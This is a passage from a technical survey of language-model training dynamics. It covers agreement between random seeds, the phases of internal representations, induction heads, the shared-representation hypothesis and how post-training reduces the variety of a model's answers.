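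Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this line of work a promising foundation but suggest that networks may instead learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be simple. Short sequences recur far more often than long ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate using ordinary text. An experiment could separate them by using training data in which some complex patterns are common and some simple ones are rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers seldom control training data this way at realistic scale because of the cost.

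### Comparing runs with different seeds

Two runs can pass through the same phases and still end up with different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, define the convergence of a training recipe in a context $c$ as

$$\mathrm{conv}(c)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

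Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The value is zero if the two models always give identical distributions and negative otherwise, so a rise means the runs are becoming more alike. Averaging over many contexts gives the expected convergence.

Runs can become less alike even while each one improves. Suppose three tokens can come next and their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Two runs start from the uniform distribution and learn slightly different things:

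| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Run B | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| KL divergence from the truth to either run | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence between the runs | 0 | 0.041 |

Both runs are now much closer to the truth, but they no longer agree. They err by the same amount in opposite directions, so the difference between them is twice either run's error. Small KL divergences grow roughly with the square of the difference, so the divergence between the runs is about four times either run's divergence from the truth. If both runs had made the same error, the divergence between them would be zero, however large the error.

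Fehlauer and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They used the PolyPythias, retrained versions of Pythia that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released with ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five of the seeds on 4,662 tokens of text from outside the training data, and identified four phases. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the phases correspond to the following amounts of text:

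| Phase | Steps | Tokens read by the end | Predictions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | 34 million | Nearly uniform | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 540 million | Approach token frequencies | Rises steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion | Begin to depend on context | Falls steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | 270 billion (last checkpoint used) | Use context more fully | Rises slowly, mostly in larger models |

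Around step 256 the runs agree because they all ignore the context. They then start to use context in different ways, and their agreement falls even though every model's loss keeps improving. The runs start to agree more again at about the time the models become able to pick up patterns from the context, an ability other researchers link to components called induction heads.

In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest hardly reconverge at all and end training about as far apart as they were at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. The small models still learn something during training. They resembled one another at the start because they all guessed almost uniformly, but by the end each makes its own imperfect predictions.

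### Which predictions depend on the seed

Agreement between runs varies by type of word. On common tokens it stays fairly high after step 256, but on rare tokens it falls steeply and ends lower than it was before training. Function words such as "the", "she" and "must" end with better agreement than nouns, adjectives and verbs. In examples from Fehlauer and colleagues, runs almost agree on the word ending "ptions", with a divergence of 0.013, but the divergence is 0.41 for "whether" and 2.87 for "LEY". Runs probably agree less on rare words because these appear only a few times in each run, so chance has more influence on what the model learns about them.

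Earlier researchers measured agreement by correlating the probabilities that two models give to the same words. Fehlauer and colleagues object that correlation can understate or overstate agreement. Two untrained models have almost the same, nearly uniform distributions, but the tiny differences within each are random, so their correlation is near zero. Conversely, in the four-token example from the start of this report, the log-probabilities at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 have a correlation of exactly 1, yet the KL divergence between the distributions is 0.08 or 0.11, depending on the direction.

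The objection applies to one of Michaelov and colleagues' results. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of their own 18 models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different architectures. This is good evidence that the models rank words similarly, but the KL divergence between them could still be substantial. However, KL divergence requires both models to use the same tokens, so it can't be used to compare most model families directly.

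The phases may also partly depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. In Pythia it rises during a warm-up period that ends around step 2,000, just when reconvergence begins, and then falls for the rest of the run. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the spread in loss between seeds was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches. The shrinking updates could therefore cause part of the slow reconvergence.

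Some evidence suggests that this is not a complete explanation. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that their three smallest models had the same learning rate but differed in how well their runs agreed. Belrose and colleagues retrained two small Pythia models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, and this did not consistently change the shape of their loss curves on nonsense text. Nobody has reported the same test for agreement between seeds, which would settle the question.

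Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They also checked the MultiBERTs, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Agreement between these models fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but there were no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the researchers could not observe the early phases.

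### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked at answers to multiple-choice questions instead of whole distributions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5% of the questions.

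Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arises because all the models start with the same wrong default answers. Each run's agreement with its own final answers rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000 and stayed level until step 10,000. It then climbed until the end of training, so each run was settling on its own answers without agreeing more with the other runs.

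This result looks less favourable than the slow reconvergence in KL divergence, but both can hold. Kappa counts only the chosen answer, and two distributions can move closer together without changing which option is most probable. The two results were also measured on different texts, and on several of the harder benchmarks every model was at chance level.

Most runs were similar in quality. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in their loss.

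Van der Wal and colleagues examined how these runs went wrong by drawing a "training map" of each one with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements and chances of leading to the other states. The measurements were statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and the map had five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state.

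The maps did not give useful early warning of failing runs, even though the outliers left the usual path long before their scores dropped. Predictions of final accuracy were reliable only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation. With the complete maps, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy among the 410-million-parameter runs. But there were only ten of these runs, and two had failed, so the regression may have done little more than separate the failures from the rest. Among the 160-million-parameter runs, none of which failed, it explained only 3% of the variance.

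### Starting weights and data order

The PolyPythias differ in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, so comparing them cannot show which one makes runs differ. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, varied each one separately in 1-billion-parameter models. They trained three models at a time on the same 100 billion tokens and had each continue the openings of up to a million web pages. They then trained a classifier to tell which of the three had written a text, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

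The classifier was right 46% of the time when both the weights and the data order differed, and 40% of the time when only the weights differed. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens did about as well when only the order differed as when both did, so the data order seems to account for most of the difference in how often the models use particular words. For comparison, the main classifier identified models from six different developers 85% of the time, where guessing would give 17%.

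Suzuki and colleagues then continued training to 1 trillion tokens. The classifier's accuracy fell during training, whether the runs differed in data order or starting weights. This fits the slow reconvergence of the larger PolyPythias and extends it to a bigger model and a longer run. However, the evidence is less direct, because a classifier given only samples can miss differences that would show in the models' probabilities.

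Other comparisons also find effects of both data order and starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning in PolyPythia-style runs. The broad pattern was the same across seeds, though somewhat more sensitive to data order than to starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a statistical signature of the starting weights survives training, even when two models are trained on identical data in the same order.

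All these runs used training data in random order, but Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested deliberate orders. They cut the Pile into fixed pieces and sorted these by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. They then trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in each order, and compared them with models trained on the same pieces in random order. At 1 billion parameters, they tested only the verb-variety and random orders.

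Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single five-state hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs in all four orders. The sequence of phases was the same for each order, but the time spent in each phase differed. The runs shared states partly because they were fitted together, but they could still have moved between those states in different sequences.

The order of the training data did affect what small models learned. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage. Most differences in training stability had shrunk in models with 410 million parameters and remained small at 1 billion.

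These results do not isolate the effect of linguistic difficulty, because sorting also changed which sources the models read at each stage. For instance, the frequency order put more computer code early and more general web pages late. The experiment supports the view that models go through the same broad phases under very different data orders more strongly than it supports putting any particular kind of text first.

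### Larger models

At larger scale, researchers mostly compare test scores between random seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Loss on ordinary text was relatively stable.

Averages over many tests vary less between runs than scores on a single test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of 3-billion-parameter models had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on BLiMP alone differed by up to 1.6 points. Models with equal scores can still behave differently. If two models each get half the questions right, they might get the same half right or opposite halves.

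There are no direct measurements of agreement between runs at the scale of current assistants. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with different seeds, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. The trend with size suggests larger runs would agree better. But Biderman and colleagues warn that chance can matter a great deal when a model is close to acquiring a new ability, because runs may then fall into separate groups that generalise in different ways. Averaging over ordinary text could hide such groups.

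The results on agreement between seeds also come almost entirely from English. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that some languages are harder for models to learn, even when the training method is identical. In the English experiments, runs ended further apart on rare words than they began. The same might happen with languages that make up a small part of the training data, but nobody has yet published the comparison.

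## How internal representations settle, and whether models come to share them

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from vectors called representations, or activations. Each layer gives every token a new vector that also reflects the tokens before it, and the last layer's vector for the final token determines the scores for the next token. These vectors can keep changing after the predictions have settled, because different vectors can produce the same scores. For example, if training rotated all the last-layer vectors and the output weights in the same way, no probability would change.

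Researchers often compare two checkpoints of one run by taking the cosine between their vectors for the same text. This doesn't work for separately trained models, because their dimensions have no common order and may differ in number. Researchers instead check whether texts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.

### Expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's representations use. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2, took the last-layer vector for the final token of each passage, and found the directions along which these vectors vary most. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

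$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

This is the effective number again, applied to directions instead of kinds of answer. A second measure, $\alpha$, describes how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest, so a larger $\alpha$ means more concentration. Both measures showed three phases, although the training loss fell almost steadily:

| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
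|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Output is repetitive and ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Probabilities come to match the frequencies of short word sequences |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | That match levels off, while accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

The "entropy" in the second phase is the entropy of the variance shares, not the output distribution, so a model's representations can spread out while its predictions become more definite.

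Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model in which some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens in the vocabulary. The model separated the common tokens first. The rare tokens then had to reuse existing directions, and because strong directions grow fastest, the variance became concentrated in them. The compression disappeared when either condition was removed. Both conditions hold in real language models, but this doesn't prove that they cause the phases there. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

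The weaker directions remain necessary after compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, slightly below chance. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. On competition mathematics, the model after reinforcement learning beat the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but lost to it when each had 256. The lower rank may reflect a loss of alternative solutions. However, effective rank describes vectors for thousands of different texts, so a rise doesn't mean that repeated answers to one prompt become more varied.

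### Features that persist

Effective rank does not reveal what the directions represent. To find out, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders, networks that describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Only a few of the 16,384 features are active at a time. Each checkpoint $c$ has its own weights for turning the feature values $\mathbf{f}$ back into its activations:

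$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_c=W_c\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_c$$

Training reduces the error of these reconstructions and penalises using many features. Because the checkpoints share one list of features, researchers can follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next.

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1B preferred verbs that agree with their subjects. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, its accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90%. Its middle-layer activations changed sharply over the same span, which includes the period when Pythia runs with different seeds diverge in their predictions.

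The researchers then estimated how much switching off each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total over three checkpoints:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
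| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared most of the important features. Early detectors for particular word pieces faded, and detectors for grammatical classes replaced them. Some important features appeared only in the last checkpoint, even though accuracy had levelled off long before. In OLMo-1B, accuracy was mostly level after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has settled internally.

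The shares give only relative importance, so a feature with a share of 0.99 may still have a small effect. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, and people labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most.

Some of the settling may come from the falling learning rate, as may some of the agreement between seeds. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, compared how OLMo 2 1B arranged a few hundred uses of common words at different checkpoints. The arrangement varied from checkpoint to checkpoint during the main part of pretraining, then converged in the later stage, as the developers reduced the learning rate to zero.

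### Induction heads

One internal change with a well-understood mechanism lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once in its input. It involves two kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a story might introduce "Zelda Quimby" (treated here as two tokens, for simplicity) and later mention "Zelda" again. A previous-token head has already added to the vector for "Quimby" the information that "Zelda" came before it. At the second "Zelda", an induction head uses that information to locate "Quimby" and raise its probability as the next token. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data.

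The induction head relies on the previous-token head, which suggests that the previous-token head develops first. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, observed that order in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The model first learned bigrams and then longer common sequences. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads, and the model became better at using its context. In the larger Pythia models, a similar improvement comes at around 4 billion training tokens.

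### Why training might go through stages

Hoogland and colleagues connect these stages to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how precisely the weights near a solution must be set. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\epsilon$, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

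$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

With a single weight $w$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 for a loss of $w^2$ and 1/4 for a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum. Making the tolerance $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller narrows the allowed range of $w$ by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. In ordinary statistical models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, but in neural networks it also depends on the training data.

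The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.45 and a $\lambda$ of 50. The simple solution has the lower free energy until about 7,100 examples, when the learner switches to the accurate one. A long period with little change followed by a rapid shift is thus what the theory predicts when two such solutions compete.

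Developers instead train language models with gradient descent, which follows a single set of weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the two processes is not yet understood, so they tested the idea by estimating $\lambda$ throughout training. For each estimate, they randomly changed the weights and measured how much the loss rose. They treated points where the estimate levelled off as boundaries between stages.

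This gave five stages, four of which matched the changes from bigrams to induction heads. Runs with other seeds divided in a similar way. Because the boundaries came from $\lambda$ alone, the match is evidence that the coefficient tracks internal changes. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the coefficient fell in some stages of the experiments, whereas in the simple trade-off it rises as the loss falls. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the main change in the fifth stage is still unknown. The language model was tiny and had only attention layers, so the result may not carry over to current assistants.

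### The shared-representation hypothesis

If training pushes every model through similar stages, separate models might also end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and claim that networks trained on different data, even some on images and others on text, are converging towards one statistical model of reality. They give three reasons for convergence and a fourth argument about where it leads.

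The first reason is that a model's representation must work for every task it learns, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. This makes agreement more likely, but the remaining options could still be very different from each other. The second is that larger networks can get closer to the best possible representation. This assumes that one exists and that different training goals share it. The third is that training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, so large models should not use their extra capacity to represent the same data in needlessly complicated ways.

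The argument about the destination uses an idealised world of separate events, in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Some learners train by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity that such a learner gives to two observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If bicycles and helmets occur together four times as often as chance would predict, $K$ is ln 4, or about 1.39, for both the images and the words. An image model and a text model would therefore learn the same similarities.

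Real images and descriptions do not match one to one. A photograph has many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their data share information. The proof also covers only this kind of learner, and language models that predict the next token are trained on a different objective.

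Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many of the ten images had their own caption among the ten captions. The score is the average share of the ten that match. Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

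*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models have recovered reality, since some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging to.

### How the score changes the result

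Unrelated representations can appear similar under some measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Longer vectors produce more chance similarity in measures that use all pairwise similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the best match among all pairs of layers is higher by chance alone. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper.

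To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data typically gave. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

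Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a much larger collection, its nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those of its caption in a language model can be captions about the same make of car. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

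*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region as a collection grows. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap was stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size. But even with a fixed number of neighbours, two vision models or two language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so scale alone does not explain the near-total loss of overlap between images and text. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

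The link with capability is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general-knowledge scores and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on school arithmetic did not correlate significantly with similarity to the vision model.

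Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their main result restores the trend only for coarse similarity. The overlap between images and text rose above 0.3 with good captions, still well below the roughly 0.5 they found between models of the same kind. On the Wikipedia data, about 100 dimensions captured most of the shared structure, while the language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

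Language models' representations agree with one another much more closely than with those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of images and compared how they ranked the similarities within each category, such as one breed of dog. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. This is strong evidence of shared representations for descriptions of everyday objects, but it doesn't show that reality causes the agreement. Language models share much of their training text and have similar designs, and either could also produce it.

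## Where post-training narrows a model's answers

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from. Early evidence came from studies of RLHF. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) described a trade-off between how well a fine-tuned model generalises and how varied its answers are. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed a pipeline step by step and reported that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers.

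### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks in which a predictable model does badly. They compared base Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. Three used part or all of Tülu 3, an open recipe of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

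When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models spread their choices fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often, and by a standard measure their choices were at least about ten times further from an even spread. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models covered the range better, but only because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from these eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, but the most common count for every post-trained model was zero.

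In the games, the opponent could see the model's move probabilities. In rock paper scissors it played whatever beat the model's most likely move, and in hide and seek it searched the most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
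| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems. A poem by the base model won for originality in all four contests and never won for pleasantness, though each contest had only five poems per model.

Each post-trained model received its prompts in its own chat format, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

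### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways a model can plausibly continue at each step. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token over an output of $N$ tokens:

$$B=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:N}$ is the output. A 20-token answer with a branching factor of 2 is as spread out as about a million equally likely answers, while one with a factor of 1.2 is as spread out as about 38.

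Computing this entropy directly would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. But the entropy equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a sampled answer, so averaging that sum over many sampled answers gives a good estimate. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt.

For long outputs there is a cheaper method. The negative log-probability of a sampled token equals the entropy of its distribution on average, though for any one token it can be higher or lower. Over a long output these differences cancel out:

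$$-\frac{1}{N}\log P(y_{1:N}\mid x)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}H(Y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

A program can therefore use just the probabilities of the tokens it sampled, without computing the entropy over the vocabulary at every step. It still needs several samples, because some outputs may pass through more points where many next tokens are plausible.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the branching factor was typically two to five times lower after post-training. At the first few tokens, it could drop from 12 before post-training to 1.2 after. It also tended to fall as the output got longer, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's own text with random tokens, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Some of the narrowing late in an answer therefore comes from the model conditioning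 on its own earlier text, which happens even without post-training.

The gap also depends on the task and the sampler. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, base Llama-3-70B had a factor of 1.31 and the instruct version 1.28. This small difference compounds, so over 100 tokens the base model's effective number of answers is ten times larger.

The large drop at the start of an answer fits an older finding. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reported that base and post-trained models rank the same token first at most positions and differ mainly on stylistic words and early tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings, such as "Sure", that lead into narrow continuations the base model already had. To test this, they generated text with base Llama-3-70B but used a word from a small instruct model wherever the base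 model had low confidence in its next word. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor dropped. The result supports the idea, but the substitutions were made exactly where the base model had the most plausible options, so the test's design may explain part of this drop.

### Three routes from one base model

The post-training stage that narrows answers the most can differ between models. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 on stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

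The most detailed comparison of stages is the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, from news summaries to contested political questions. The models lie on three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** models learn from about 2.3 million worked answers with written reasoning, which two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, produced. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follow.
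- **Instruct** models start from the fine-tuned Think model and train on about 2.2 million further examples from more sources, with the reasoning removed. They then go through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
- **RL-Zero** models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six, with different rewards or lengths of training.

The table shows how the mean embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks:

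| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

In the Instruct row, fine-tuning began with a model whose variety had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on the broader data raised it to 62%. This restored 89% of the loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 12% on stories, and on two tasks variety fell further.

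DPO took little from Think and much more from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after Think's fine-tuning, the preferred and rejected responses were both close to what the model would already write, so DPO had little left to remove. On school arithmetic, DPO even raised Instruct's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%. What a stage does clearly depends on the model that enters it. (The next section explains why optimising for reward tends to concentrate answers at all.)

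RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because most of these models had hardly improved. They solved 50% to 61% of the arithmetic problems at a single attempt, against 56% for the base model, and a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The exception was a version trained longer on code, which went from 2% to 67% on the programming test HumanEval while its answers stayed as varied as the base model's.

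### Meaning and wording

In stories, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while EAD, which counts different word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 and EAD rose from 0.24 to 0.74. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied wording to express much the same content.

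That conclusion needs two qualifications. EAD counts distinct word sequences across the whole set of answers, so it also falls when a single answer repeats itself, and the base model's low scores may partly reflect this repetition. On arithmetic and programming, wording narrowed along with meaning. Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K, and from 0.59 to 0.46 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

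Post-training also did not always make the answers agree. On the contradiction scale, where values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh entailments, Think's stories scored 1.12, only a little below the base model's 1.16. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency.

Both final models wrote less varied stories than the base model, but the stories were individually better. The judging model preferred them to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. It compared only two stories at a time, however, so it could not penalise a model for writing nearly the same story sixteen times.

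### Answers without written reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself push every sample towards the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer at once. They scored only the final answer in both cases.

They report that variety did not recover on any task. For twelve of the fifteen tasks this is roughly right, since the final Think model's embedding distance changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. On the three summarisation tasks, however, their own figures show a large rise:

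| Summaries | Distance with reasoning | Without | Preferred to reference, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries. Accuracy also fell on other tasks, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. For most tasks, then, written reasoning makes answers more reliable but is not why they are alike. The test is rough, because the model had learned to answer only after reasoning.

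### Removed errors and lost alternatives

How much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes differs from test to test. The last column below divides the fall in embedding distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers, using Karouzos and colleagues' averages for the base and final Instruct models:

| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
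| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
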